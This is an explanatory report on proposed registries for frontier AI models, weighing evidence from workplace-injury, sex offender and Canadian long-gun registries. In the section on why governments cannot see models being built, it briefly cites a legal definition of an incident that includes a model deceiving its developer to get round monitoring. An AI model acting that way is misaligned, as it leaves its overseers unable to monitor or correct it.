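# Mandatory registries for frontier AI models: what evidence from other registries shows

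## What a registry is and how it might reduce harm

A registry is an official list that the law requires people, firms or products to be on, with set information about each. Governments keep registries of things such as births, companies, land, cars, doctors and pesticides. In the past few years, legislators and scholars have proposed registries for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the companies that build them and the accidents that involve them, and some of these proposals have become law. Supporters expect these registries to reduce harm by letting officials see a technology that companies develop in private. But reporting takes time, can expose secrets and may discourage useful work. Most of the evidence on whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks comes from older registries in other fields.

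*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) defines registration as a formal requirement that a person, business, property or type of good be known to a government agency to take part legally in a jurisdiction. Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, traces the practice to taxation. The Qin dynasty imposed legal surnames in China in the 4th century BCE, and tax officials elsewhere drew maps showing who held each plot of land. Product registries came much later, as states began to regulate goods as well as trades and professions.

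### Registries, licences, notifications and incident reports

Anyone who opens a food business in England, Wales or Northern Ireland must register with the local council at least 28 days before trading. According to the Food Standards Agency's *Getting ready to start your food business* (2025), registration is free and the council cannot refuse it. The council learns that the business exists and where it is, but registration involves no assessment of the person running it.

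A licence, by contrast, is permission that an authority can refuse on the merits. Taxi (or "hackney carriage") drivers need one. The English and Welsh law on *Hackney carriages and private hire vehicles* (2020) forbids a district council from licensing a driver unless it is satisfied that the applicant is "a fit and proper person".

A notification duty requires someone to tell a regulator when something crosses a legal threshold. In Great Britain, the client for a large building job must notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. HSE's *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* sets the threshold at work expected to last more than 30 working days with more than 20 people on site at once, or to take more than 500 person days in total. The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty for some general-purpose AI models.

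An incident report is an account of a harmful or dangerous event that someone must send to an authority within a set time. British employers file them under the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations, or RIDDOR. HSE's *Types of reportable incidents* includes deaths, amputations, most fractures, any injury that keeps a worker from normal duties for more than seven days in a row, and some dangerous events that hurt nobody. HSE's *When do I need to report an incident?* gives a deadline of 10 days for most of these and 15 for the seven-day injuries.

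In practice, registries overlap with notification and incident-reporting schemes. An authority that files every notification of a large building site ends up with a register of those sites, and one that files every incident report ends up with a registry of incidents. The distinction between a registry and a licence matters more, because a licensing system lets an official refuse permission.

Advocates of AI registries have mostly preferred registration to licensing. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues argue in *AI Model Registries* (2024) that licensing suits mature industries, where regulators understand the hazards and know which precautions work. AI safety testing had not reached that point when they wrote, so regulators would have had no agreed test for granting a license. However, an office that can only record models cannot stop the release of a dangerous one.

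### What a frontier model is and what training compute measures

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, meaning that a single system can write software, translate a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Statutes need a more precise definition, so US state laws set a threshold for the computation used in training. New York's law, as published in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), covers models with broad training data and general uses whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). California's statute, reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, uses the same figure. A frontier developer is an organisation that has trained such a model or has begun to.

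That number is the model's training compute. An AI model consists largely of numerical settings called weights, billions of them or more. During training, computers combine the weights with data through multiplication and addition, compare the result with the desired one, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat. Training compute is the total number of these multiplications and additions. New York's count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

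Nobody would reach the threshold by accident on an office computer. A hypothetical chip that does 10^15 operations a second would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach it. Twenty thousand such chips working together would need about 58 days.

Training compute measures the effort put into a model, and lawmakers use it as a stand-in for ability. McKernon and colleagues explain that ability tends to rise with compute, the amount of training data and the number of weights, while direct tests of what a model can do were still too poor in 2024 to base a legal definition on. Developers can also plan how much compute they will use. New York's definition of a frontier developer includes those who intend to use the specified amount of compute, so the duty can apply before anybody knows what the finished model can do.

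A compute threshold can miss dangerous models. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that a specialised biology model might need far less compute and still be dangerous in its own field. A developer with a more efficient training method can also reach the same ability with fewer operations. Hadfield replies that the threshold is meant to mark the point beyond which the state does not know what models exist, and was never meant to mark where danger starts.

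### Why governments cannot easily see one being built

Outsiders can't see a training run the way they can see a building going up, because it happens inside a company's computers. Hadfield lists trade secret law, confidentiality agreements and employees' duty of silence as barriers that keep outsiders from knowing about it. With most other technologies, regulators can get round secrecy once the product is on sale. They can buy a car and crash it, take a medical device apart, or read the patent, and established physics or biology helps them predict how the product will behave.

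Little of this works for a frontier model. Anyone can question a chatbot, but an outsider cannot see the training data or be sure that the developer has not changed the model since the last test. Universities cannot afford to build a copy and experiment on it. Even developers that publish their models' weights usually keep their data and methods private. No theory predicts which abilities will appear as models grow, so knowing the data and methods would not be enough to tell what a model can do. Hadfield concludes that most of what governments know is what companies have chosen to disclose.

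A law could require the registration of models, developers or incidents. A model registry has an entry for each system, with its compute, data, test results and known risks. Hadfield and two co-authors proposed a national one in 2023. A developer registry records companies, their owners and a contact person. New York has chosen this form, and from January 1, 2027 the largest developers will need a current disclosure statement on file to develop or operate a frontier model in the state (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). With such a registry, officials know whom to contact but not what the company is training. An incident registry gains an entry only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. New York's definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its own developer to get round monitoring, which the developer could miss.

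### Five routes from a registry to less harm

A registry reduces harm only if somebody behaves differently because it exists, and there are five main ways that could happen. The case for them in AI comes largely from people who want a registry, including Hadfield, who also co-wrote *AI Model Registries*. When McKernon and colleagues compare AI with drugs, chemicals and nuclear material, they describe what those registries contain and how officials use them, but they don't count the injuries the registries prevented.

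A registry lets officials watch registrants (the people or organisations required to be on the list) more closely. If officials know who holds a hazard and where, they can inspect, ask questions and spot trouble early. The New York legislature gave this reason for its reporting rules, which let government "monitor effectively" if dangerous capabilities emerge, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate. Such monitoring depends on staff with the time and skill to read the entries and the legal power to act on them.

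A public registry may reduce harm because the public, buyers or investors may react to what it contains. If a factory must publish what it emits, neighbours may complain and shareholders may sell, and the owner may clean up to avoid both. For sex offender registries, telling people who is registered is usually called public notification. Publication works this way only if readers understand the entries and can act on them. A confidential registry, which only officials can see, would largely lose this effect. Hadfield nevertheless prefers confidentiality for frontier models and compares it with the handling of tax records. Publication could also do harm. McKernon and colleagues point out that details of training methods might help people who lack the skill to use them safely.

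Deterrence prevents harm because people expect to be caught or punished. A registry can make it easier to trace an event to a person, and the prospect of being listed may itself put others off. But people who plan harm have the most reason to stay off the list. McKernon and colleagues want developers that fail to register to be fined a share of their annual turnover. If registration is required only above a threshold such as 10^26 operations, a developer could also avoid it by stopping just short. Whether the public gains from that depends on whether the model it gave up would have been dangerous.

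Officials can withdraw a registration. Hadfield's plan would enforce this through a duty on customers. A business that buys access to a model would face penalties unless it checked that the model was registered, much as employers must check a worker's right to work. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that its rivals had not tested for, officials could suspend the registration, and buyers would have to stop using the model, which would take it off the market. For this to happen quickly, software might have to check the model's status each time it sends a request to the developer's servers. This would not work for a company that has downloaded a model and runs it on its own machines, and Hadfield leaves open whether the duty should cover such a company. Buyers' checks also would not cover a model that its developer uses only in-house.

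If officials can remove a model from the registry because they judge it too dangerous, registration becomes a licence that everyone receives automatically but the state can later revoke. People who support a registry because it is lighter than licensing have reason to look closely at this power.

Finally, officials can learn enough from a registry to write better rules. Staff who see every entry can compare developers, notice which tests some of them skip, and advise legislators. HSE uses injury reports in roughly this way, to find the industries and activities where prevention is most needed. The benefit is slow and hard to credit to the registry, because a rule may prevent an accident years after it is written, and no statistic will connect the two.

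These routes can work against each other. A developer that expects its entry to be published or to lead to a fine will probably include less detail, so officials will learn less from it.

### Coverage, accuracy, effect on harm and cost

Four measures make it possible to compare a list of gun owners with a list of chemical plants.

A registry's coverage is the share of the entries it should contain that it does contain. Measuring coverage requires comparing the registry with an independent source, because the registry alone doesn't show what is missing. For workplace injuries, HSE uses the Labour Force Survey, a national survey of workers that includes questions designed to match the RIDDOR rules. From that comparison, HSE's *RIDDOR Background Quality Report* (2025) estimates that employers report around half of reportable non-fatal injuries to employees. For deaths, HSE investigates every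 case and believes it knows of virtually all of them.

Accuracy is how closely the entries match the facts, and a registry can have complete coverage and still be full of errors. HSE's online form rejects an accident dated in the future, but it cannot detect when an employer gives the wrong cause. HSE mainly accepts the details of non-fatal injuries as reported, because it has no efficient way to verify them all, but it checks deaths against other records.

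A registry's effect on harm is the change in deaths, injuries or losses that it caused. This is the most important measure and usually the hardest to establish. A registry with good coverage and accuracy may still have no effect if nobody reads it.

The downsides of a registry include the registrants' time, the salaries of the officials who run it and the risk that secrets leak. They also include chilling effects, meaning lawful and useful activity that people give up because of a rule's burden or risk. McKernon and colleagues worry in particular about small firms, and about reporting demands so heavy that they deter compliance. Chilling effects are hard to count because they are things that did not happen, such as a model nobody trained.

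### Estimating an effect when places adopt at different times

Researchers often estimate a registry's effect with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose three states record cases of some harm per 100,000 people. The numbers are invented.

| State | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (registry from the start of year 2) | 120 | 105 | 90 |
| B (registry from the start of year 3) | 100 | 95 | 80 |
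| C (no registry) | 80 | 75 | 70 |

In year 2, harm fell by 15 in state A and by 5 in B and C, which had no registry at the time. Something else, perhaps better hospitals, was lowering harm everywhere, so the registry can't be credited with the full drop in A. The estimate is the change in A minus the change in the comparison states: −15 − (−5) = −10, or 10 cases prevented per 100,000 people. Comparing A with C in year 2 alone would be even more misleading. The registry would look harmful because A had 30 more cases, but A started from a higher level.

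The calculation assumes that A would have followed the same trend as the others without a registry. Researchers check whether the states followed similar trends in earlier years, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it. The assumption can fail if a state adopts a registry right after an unusually bad year, when harm would have fallen anyway, or passes a second law in the same month.

Different adoption dates give researchers more comparisons, but some of them are misleading. When B adopts in year 3, its harm falls by 15, against 5 in C, and the estimate is again −10. Comparing B with A instead gives an estimated effect of zero, because harm in A also fell by 15 that year. The registry worked in both states, but its effect in A was still growing (it prevented 10 cases in year 2 and 20 in year 3), so A was a poor comparison for B. A statistical model that pools all states and years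 can make this comparison without the researcher noticing. Sound studies compare new adopters with places that have not adopted yet.

The method needs many places to compare and a harm common enough to count, and frontier AI offers neither. Developers sell the same models everywhere, so a registry in one state could also change what people use in the next, and comparing the two states would then show no difference even if the registry worked. New York's law is aimed at catastrophes that cause more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The number of those would probably be zero both before and after a registry, whether or not it worked.

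### Why fewer reports need not mean less harm

If 1,000 workers are injured every year, and employers report 60 per cent of the injuries in one year and 45 per cent in the next, reports fall from 600 to 450. That is a drop of a quarter with no change in the number of injuries.

Something like this may be happening in Great Britain. *Workplace risks revealed* (2025), by the consultancy WorkNest, reports that the number of workers who said in the national survey that they had been injured rose from 604,000 in 2023/24 to 680,000 in 2024/25, while employers' reports fell from 61,663 to 59,219. *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year* (Ingham, 2026) gives figures of 688,000 and 58,298 for 2025/26. The survey includes minor injuries that employers need not report, and its estimates vary a little from year to year by chance. But the longer trends also diverge. HSE describes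 a downward trend in the reported rate, while the survey rate in the three years to 2024/25 stayed close to its level in 2018/19.

Changes in the reporting rules have the same effect. In April 2012 the threshold for reporting an absence went from more than three days to more than seven, which removed injuries causing absences of four to seven days from the reports without preventing any of them. HSE warns readers not to treat year-on-year changes in the reports as trends in accidents.

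Studies can also underestimate a registry's benefits. A new duty to report may increase recorded harm in its first years because more accidents are reported, even as the actual number falls. Difference-in-differences does not correct this error if the harm figures come from the registry under study. The more trustworthy studies use harm data collected independently of the registry, such as deaths or hospital admissions.

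## Sex offender registries in the United States

Between the early 1990s and about 2005, US states turned police lists of convicted sex offenders into public websites. They did so at different times and in different steps, which lets researchers compare confidential registries with public ones. This comparison is relevant to AI because Hadfield wants a registry of frontier models to stay confidential. Sex offences are also common enough to measure, and the figures come from police crime reports rather than the registries.

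### From police lists to public websites

California created one of the first sex offender registries in 1947, but registries became widespread only in the 1990s. In 1994 Congress passed the Jacob Wetterling Act, which required states to set up registries for the police or risk losing federal money. People leaving prison or probation after a sex offence gave their name, address, description and criminal history, and the police generally kept this information private. Officers could watch registrants more closely and had a list of people to check when a crime happened nearby.

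In the same year, a neighbour with a previous conviction for a sex crime killed Megan Kanka, a child in New Jersey. Many people believed she would have lived if her parents had known about his conviction. The federal Megan's Law of 1996 therefore required states to tell local residents who the registrants were and where they lived.

States have told the public about registered sex offenders by letting people read a paper registry at a police station, by putting the registry online, or by notifying neighbours through officers, letters or newspaper notices. Researchers call the last method active notification. Texas started its police registry in 1991, opened it to the public and began active notification in 1995, and launched a website in 1999. Every state now has a registry website. *The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification* (Zgoba and Mitchell, 2021) puts the number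 of registrants at more than 935,000. Canada still lets only law enforcement see its registry.

Prescott and Rockoff (2011), in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?*, used differences in when states adopted these laws to estimate the separate effects of registration and notification on crime. Their difference-in-differences estimates would mislead if states had passed the laws because sex offences were rising, but Prescott and Rockoff think this unlikely. Legislatures often acted after one or two notorious crimes, under federal deadlines, and on their own schedules (the Texas and North Dakota legislatures hold regular sessions only every second year). Reported sex offences were falling nationally at the time.

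### How publication could deter some people and provoke others

Prescott and Rockoff start from a simple economic model of crime. In it, people offend less when punishment is more likely or harsher, or when victims are harder to reach, and more when crime looks attractive compared with a law-abiding life.

A confidential registry mainly makes the people on it more likely to be punished for crimes, especially those against neighbours and acquaintances, because local police know where to look. For everyone else, it adds only some extra paperwork and police attention if they are convicted.

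Publication adds much more to the punishment for a first offence than for a later one, because a first conviction now brings years of public exposure on top of prison. Registrants face that exposure whether or not they offend again, so another conviction adds little to it. Losing a job, a home or friends also makes a law-abiding life less rewarding. Neighbours who know about a registrant may keep their distance or watch more carefully, which should reduce crime. The model can't predict whether publication makes registrants more or less likely to reoffend overall.

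The crime data don't show whether an offender was on a registry, so Prescott and Rockoff used the registry's size to separate its effect on registrants from its effect on potential first offenders. Massachusetts applied its law of October 1996 to anyone convicted since August 1981, and nearly 8,000 people were on the registry when it began. Michigan's law of October 1995 covered only people convicted or released from then on, so its registry started empty. An empty registry can't change what registrants do, but the threat of being listed may already deter others. Any effect that grows as names are added should therefore come from registrants. This assumes that potential first offenders don't react to the registry's size, and Prescott and Rockoff doubt that many of them know how large it is.

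In simplified form, their equation is:

offences = b₀R + b₁N + (b₂R + b₃N) × S + other factors

R is 1 if the state has a registry and 0 if not. N is defined the same way for public notification, and S is the number of registrants per 10,000 people. The terms b₀ and b₁ measure effects on people outside the registry, and b₂ and b₃ measure effects on registrants. The other factors include each police agency's usual crime level, the year, the month, and local income, unemployment and age mix.

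### What Prescott and Rockoff found

They applied the equation to 328,260 sex offences that police recorded in 15 states between 1991 and 2005. The average rate was 9.17 offences a year per 10,000 people, and the average registry had about 16 names per 10,000.

| Change in reported sex offences a year, per 10,000 people | Registration | Public notification |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the law with an empty registry | +0.362 (not significant) | −1.171 |
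| Effect of each registrant per 10,000 people | −0.098 | +0.082 |

Confidential registration did not seem to deter people outside the registry, but offences fell as the number of registrants grew. For a registry of average size, the net change was about 1.2 fewer offences per 10,000 people (0.362 − 0.098 × 16 ≈ −1.2), a drop of 13 per cent. If registration had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 times in 100.

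By contrast, publication reduced offences by about 13 per cent by deterring people outside the registry, but the benefit shrank with each additional registrant. With 4.7 registrants per 10,000 people, publication prevented another 0.78 offences. For a registry of average size, it prevented another 0.14, a figure statistically indistinguishable from zero. The benefit falls to zero at about 14 registrants per 10,000 people (1.171 divided by 0.082). The national total of 935,000 registrants is about 28 per 10,000 people, twice that level.

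The types of victim partly support the model. After registration, offences fell against neighbours and acquaintances, whom police can most easily link to a registrant, but not against strangers. The increase in offences that came with larger public registries was spread across all kinds of victim, as one would expect if exposure had made a law-abiding life less worthwhile in general.

Prescott and Rockoff also ran the analysis on six crimes that the laws should not affect, such as car theft and fraud, and found almost no link. Leaving out any one state did not change the results. When they allowed each state its own long-term trend, the estimated deterrent effect of notification fell by more than half and lost statistical significance, although the apparent rise in reoffending remained significant. Registries usually grow steadily, so a trend line absorbs much of the effect the researchers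 wanted to measure.

Two weaknesses are harder to test. Victims report fewer than half of rapes and sexual assaults to the police, and a registry may change how willing they are to report. Prescott and Rockoff expected publicity to affect parents' reports of child abuse more than reports of adult rape, but found similar results for both. The model also pools all states and months, so early adopters may be a poor comparison for later ones.

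The estimate for registration also looks too large. At 0.098 fewer offences per registrant, sixteen registrants would mean about 1.6 fewer offences, or 17 per cent of the average rate. Agan and Prescott's *Offenders and SORN Laws* (2021), a review of research on sex offender registration and notification (SORN), describes a New York study by Sandler, Freeman and Socia (2008). About 95 per cent of sex offence arrests there involved people with no record of sex offences, and the registry did not change that share. Registrants who account for roughly 5 per cent of offences cannot produce a 17 per cent fall by offending less. New York was not among the 15 states, and arrests miss many crimes. But police know where registrants live, so arrests should, if anything, overstate registrants' share of offences. Registration may still have reduced reoffending, though probably by less than this estimate.

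### What happened to people on the registries

Agan (2011), in *Sex Offender Registries*, looked more directly at reoffending, running three tests on separate sets of data. Using crime figures from almost every state, she found that reported rape did not fall after a registry began or went online, but arrests for a wider range of sex offences did fall after registries went online. When she used registry size to separate registrants from other people, first offences had fallen and reoffending had risen, much as in Prescott and Rockoff's results.

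Agan then followed 9,623 sex offenders released from prisons in 15 states in 1994, some into states that already had a registry and others into states that did not. The two groups' rates of rearrest and reconviction for sex crimes did not differ significantly, and any difference pointed towards more reoffending under a registry. Few states had public websites in 1994, so this mostly tests confidential registration. Finally, she mapped crimes and registrants' homes in Washington, DC, and found no change in risk near those homes after the city published its list. She had only the registrants' current addresses, so she had to assume that they rarely moved.

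Zgoba and Mitchell's meta-analysis combined 42 results from 18 studies, covering a reported 474,640 people, into one estimate. The odds ratio was 0.962, meaning that the odds of reoffending were about 4 per cent lower with the laws than without them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible values ranged from 0.685 to 1.351, which includes both a substantial fall and a substantial rise. For sexual reoffending alone, the ratio was 0.978, also not significant.

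This is weaker evidence than the number of people suggests. The total of 474,640 includes 328,260 crime reports from Prescott and Rockoff, which are not individuals followed over time. Without them the total is about 146,000. Zgoba and Mitchell give that study an odds ratio of 1.499, which is the result of treating 0.405 as the logarithm of an odds ratio. But 0.405 is Prescott and Rockoff's estimate, in one version of their model, of how many offences per 10,000 people an empty registry adds, so it is not an odds ratio and does not concern registrants. Removing the study would change the combined ratio only slightly, to about 0.94 by a rough calculation.

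The studies' results also differ greatly. Bouffard and Askew's (2019) study of Harris County, Texas, is listed as showing an 82 per cent fall in reoffending, although according to Agan and Prescott its own analysis of trends over time found that the laws made no difference. Another study shows odds of reoffending 25 times higher under the laws. Chance explains almost none of this variation, and studies with weak designs were not excluded. An average of such results is a poor guide to what any particular law did.

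### Reconciling the results

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Prescott and Rockoff counted all reported sex offences, and first-time offenders commit most of those. A law that deters some potential first-time offenders can reduce the total without changing what registrants do. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis followed only people with convictions, so they could not detect this deterrence.

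Many studies also treat registration and notification as one policy. In Prescott and Rockoff's estimates, each registrant lowers offences by 0.098 under registration and raises them by 0.082 under notification. The net fall is only 0.016, so a study of both laws at once would probably find no effect, just as it would if neither law changed the number of offences. Agan and Prescott acknowledge that the evidence fits either offsetting effects or no effects.

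Agan and Prescott wrote the two largest studies in their own review (Prescott with Rockoff), but their conclusions do not depend on those two alone. They found only one credible study in which publication reduced reoffending, Duwe and Donnay's (2008) study of a Minnesota programme that notified the public only about the highest-risk tenth of offenders. Reoffending was lower among 155 such people than among similar offenders, but officials had considerable discretion over whom to include, which may have made the groups less comparable. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy reviewed seven rigorous evaluations of reoffending and also found no significant effect.

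The evidence that publication deters first offences is stronger, though still mixed. Letourneau and colleagues (2010) found that first-time arrests in South Carolina fell by 11 per cent after the state opened its registry to the public, but they found no further fall when the registry went online. The 11 per cent fall is close to Prescott and Rockoff's estimate of 13 per cent.

Much less is known about confidential registration, since most states used it alone for only a few years. Besides Prescott and Rockoff's result, the evidence includes Agan's study of mostly confidential registries and the Harris County study, neither of which found a reduction. In a study of six states, Bierie and Budd (2020) found that police closed cases involving strangers sooner when they had a registry to consult. Every state now publishes its registry, so researchers can no longer repeat the comparison in the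 United States.

### Wrong addresses and missing people

People who check a website to see who lives nearby need the entries to be correct. In *How Many Sex Offenders Really Live Among Us?*, Ackerman, Levenson and Harris (2012) adjusted the counts in five states for people who were in prison, deported, dead or living elsewhere. This removed 43 per cent of registrants, ranging from 25 per cent in Texas to 60 per cent in Florida. In a University of Washington news release (2012), Ackerman said that inflated lists make it "hard for the public to discern risk" and that more accurate ones would help police monitor the people who need it.

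A registry can also lose track of people who are still in the community. In January 2003 the Associated Press reported that California did not know where 44 per cent of its 76,350 registrants were, according to Police Magazine's *33,000 California Sex Offenders Missing* (2003). That August the state auditor found about 23,000 records whose addresses had not been updated for at least a year, including 14,000 that had not been updated for at least five years. According to the Los Angeles Times, the auditor explained that most of these offenders had not registered again.

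Washington State did better by having officers visit registrants every year to confirm their details, instead of waiting for them to report. Officials there could not find 10 per cent of 17,105 offenders, according to CBS News. The two states may have counted missing people differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that checking entries matters as much as requiring them.

Failing to register is itself a crime, but it may be a poor predictor of whether someone will commit another sex offence. Some registrants hide deliberately, while others miss a deadline or misunderstand the rules. Agan and Prescott treat these violations separately from sex offences because the link between them is unclear. Prosecuting more people for missed paperwork would improve a registry's coverage but might not make anyone safer.

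### The costs to registrants and their neighbours

When registries are made public, registrants can lose jobs, housing and relationships, and some are harassed. Their families suffer some of these harms too. Two studies cited by Prescott and Rockoff found that house prices fall near registrants' homes. Several other studies found that notification did little to reassure neighbours.

*How Public Registries Obscure Sexual Recidivism Risk* (Hanson, Marquez Alcala and Prescott, 2025) found that 55 per cent of Michigan registrants living in the community had a job in January 2023. About 3 per cent were homeless, and around one in ten had been homeless at some point since registering. These figures do not show how much of this the registry caused, since people with criminal records struggle to find work anyway and more than a quarter of these registrants were at least 60.

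If reoffending rises because of these losses, the evidence applies only partly to AI. A developer would join a registry because of what it builds, and the entry would not mark it as a criminal. Publishing the entry might expose the developer's secrets, but would be unlikely to make lawful business less rewarding the way a public criminal record makes ordinary life harder.

### Low-risk names on Michigan's registry

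A registry can also be too long to be useful. Hanson and his colleagues, who are expert witnesses for registrants who sued Michigan, had data on all 45,145 people on the state's registry because the state had to hand it over in the lawsuit. About 3 to 5 per cent of registrants had a new conviction for a sex offence within five years of returning to the community, and 10 per cent within 20 years. Convictions understate offending, because many sex crimes never reach a court.

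The risk of another sex offence fell the longer people lived in the community without committing one. The researchers estimated that about half of the 35,000 registrants living in the community were no more likely to commit a sex offence than men in general, whose lifetime risk is about 2 per cent. They had to assume that the registrants' initial risk was similar to that of offenders elsewhere. The share was 47 per cent if every registrant had since been convicted of some other crime and 57 per cent if none had. They do not credit the registry for the low risk, because their risk model relies almost entirely on data from places that don't publish registries.

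Michigan assigns registrants to three tiers according to their offence. Tier III has the strictest rules, with reporting four times a year for life, and contains 70 per cent of registrants in the community. Hanson and colleagues compared the tiers with a standard risk score based on age and criminal history, which was available for about 4,650 registrants who had recently been in prison. The score was above average for 63 per cent of people in Tier I, the lowest tier, and 28 per cent in Tier III, so the public cannot rely on Tier III to identify the most dangerous registrants.

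Few states take account of how long a registrant has gone without offending. In 2024 an Oregon appeals court ruled that officials had to assess a registrant's present risk. The legislature changed the law the next year, and under the state's new rules, officials must assess the risk the person posed when released.

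## Firearm registries in Canada, New Zealand and US states

Firearm registries depend on owners coming forward, often when officials don't know who they are, whereas courts supply the names for sex offender registries. Canada's registry of rifles and shotguns ran far over budget and lasted from 1998 to 2012. New Zealand abandoned a similar registry in 1983 and started another forty years later. Several US states have required owners of certain rifles to register them, but most owners seem not to have complied.

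### Canada's long-gun registry, 1995 to 2012

Canada has registered handguns since 1934. It also registered long guns (rifles and shotguns) during the Second World War, but destroyed those records after the war. In 1989 a gunman killed 14 women at the École Polytechnique in Montreal, and two rounds of new gun laws followed. The second, the Firearms Act of 1995, required every gun owner to hold a licence by January 1, 2001 and to register every gun by January 1, 2003. To get a licence, owners had to pass a review of whether they could safely have a gun, while registration recorded which guns they had.

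The Canadian government estimated that 2.46 million people owned 7.9 million guns. Many provinces thought that registering them all would do little to reduce violent crime. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002), five provinces, including Alberta and British Columbia, refused to administer the Firearms Act, so the federal government had to administer it there. Alberta challenged the law in court, with support from other provinces and territories, but lost at the Supreme Court in June 2000.

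In May 2006 a new Canadian government announced an amnesty for some long-gun owners, and in June it introduced a bill to end the registration of most long guns. Parliament abolished the long-gun registry in April 2012. According to *Effet de l'assouplissement du contrôle des armes à feu sur les homicides* (Viau-Deschênes, 2018), owners still needed a licence and had to register handguns and other restricted weapons, but the law required officials to destroy the long-gun records and no longer required sellers to keep a record of sales. Quebec sued to obtain the records of its own residents, lost in the Supreme Court in 2015, and then set up a provincial registry that took effect in January 2018.

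### A budget of C$2 million and a bill of C$946 million

In 1995 the Department of Justice told Parliament that the new system would cost C$119 million over five years and that fees would cover C$117 million of this. By March 2005 the net cost was C$946 million, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006).

These sums cover licensing as well as registration, so the registry alone cost less. In 2004 the government capped spending on registration at C$25 million a year. By 2006 the whole programme was receiving about C$82 million a year. However, the department's estimates left out what provinces spent on enforcement and what owners, clubs and shops spent on complying.

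Several causes of the overrun had little to do with the cost of keeping a registry. The regulations arrived late, and the federal government had to build its own offices in the provinces that opted out. Contractors began work on a replacement computer system before its legal rules were settled, and by 2006 that system was expected to cost at least C$90 million. The plan had also assumed that gun owners would pay for the registry, which many of them opposed, but the government lowered and refunded fees. By March 2002 the programme had collected only C$59 million after refunds, and in 2004 the government abolished the fee for registering a gun.

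### How complete and accurate the records were

A government statement from early 2004, on openparliament.ca, put the number of registered guns at almost 7 million, about 88 per cent of the 7.9 million guns the government estimated were in Canada. Nobody had counted the guns, and the estimate may have been too low. *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada* (Langmann, 2020) cites a 2017 international survey that estimated 34.7 guns for every 100 Canadians. At that rate, the 32 million people living in Canada in 2004 would have had about 11 million guns, and the registry would have covered about 63 per cent of them. Canadians may have bought many guns between 2004 and 2017, so the true coverage was probably between 63 and 88 per cent.

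Officials also had trouble with guns they already knew about. An older registry listed about 1.2 million handguns and other restricted or prohibited weapons, and their owners had to register them again by 2003. About half had not done so when the auditors reported in 2006. Some of the old entries were probably out of date, since a 1994 study had found many errors in them.

Accuracy suffered because the government wanted more people to register. To meet the deadline, it accepted incomplete forms and relied on owners to describe their own guns, planning to correct the entries whenever a gun changed hands. By October 2004, 27 per cent of registered guns had been verified. Over the following months, almost 142,000 more were checked for the first time when they changed owners. These checks found the wrong make on 12 per cent of certificates, the wrong action (such as bolt action or semi-automatic)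 on 9 per cent and the wrong serial number on 3 per cent. Only 0.1 per cent were in the wrong legal class, so the registry was fairly reliable on what kind of licence an owner needed.

The checks were weak. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that volunteers did them after three hours of training and could verify their own guns. A fifth of the checks took place by telephone. Officials did not compare addresses with any other government database, and 23 per cent of the letters telling owners that their registration had been revoked came back undelivered.

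### How police used the registry

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, connected the registry to the database that officers across Canada use to look up people and vehicles. Police could check whether a gun found in a car was legal, whether there might be guns in a house they were about to enter, and which guns to collect when a court banned someone from having them. By 2010 the RCMP counted more than 10,000 queries a day. Many of these ran automatically when an officer looked up a name or an address for some other reason, so the total is a poor measure of how often the answer mattered.

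Police had less success in acting on the records. Between July and October 2005, officials revoked the registration of 2,653 guns because their owners' licences had expired. They did not know what had happened to about 1,650 of these guns (62 per cent). The firearms centre had no power to seize them and could only write to or telephone the local police, who did not have to report back. The registry had identified people who could no longer legally keep their guns, but nobody had a duty to make sure that the guns were gone.

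### Whether gun homicides fell

The auditors did not examine whether the programme saved lives, and researchers who have studied the question disagree. Blais, Gagné and Linteau (2011), in *L'effet des lois en matière de contrôle des armes à feu*, found that gun homicides fell by 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the province, after the laws of 1977 and 1995. The fall was clearest for killings with rifles and shotguns, and killings by other methods did not rise to offset it. They attributed the fall to reduced access to guns, not to the longer prison sentences in the same laws.

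Langmann, an emergency physician at McMaster University, found no link between any of Canada's gun laws and homicide in a 2012 study of national data from 1974 to 2008. Unemployment and the age of the population were linked to homicide. *Lethal Firearm-Related Violence Against Canadian Women* (McPhedran and Mauser, 2013) found that the laws had no effect on the number of women killed with guns between 1974 and 2009. One test showed a possible shift around 1982, too early for the registry to have caused it. Global News describes Langmann as a vocal opponent of gun control measures, but the dispute is about choices in the analysis that readers can judge for themselves.

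The studies disagree on when the 1995 law took effect. Longer sentences began in 1996, the registration system in December 1998, compulsory licences in 2001 and compulsory registration of long guns in 2003. The data used by Blais and colleagues end in 2004, so they cover only two years after the registration deadline. Langmann (2025), in *A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"*, argues that Blais and colleagues could not have measured an effect of a registry that was not compulsory until 2003. This goes too far, because owners had already been registering guns for four years. Langmann's own later study, which ends in 2016, tests for changes in 1991, 1994 and 2001, so it does not test the registration deadline either.

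Studies also differ in whether they analyze provinces or the whole country. Each province enforces the gun laws in its own way, and national totals mostly reflect Ontario and Quebec. Linteau and Blais (2012), in *L'effet de la Loi C-68 sur les homicides au Québec*, argue that national studies can therefore miss an effect that exists in only some places. They also object to studies that group all guns together, since the 1995 law changed much more for owners of rifles than for owners of handguns, which were already registered. Langmann (2012) separated the two and still found no effect. Provincial homicide counts are small, however, so they vary a lot by chance.

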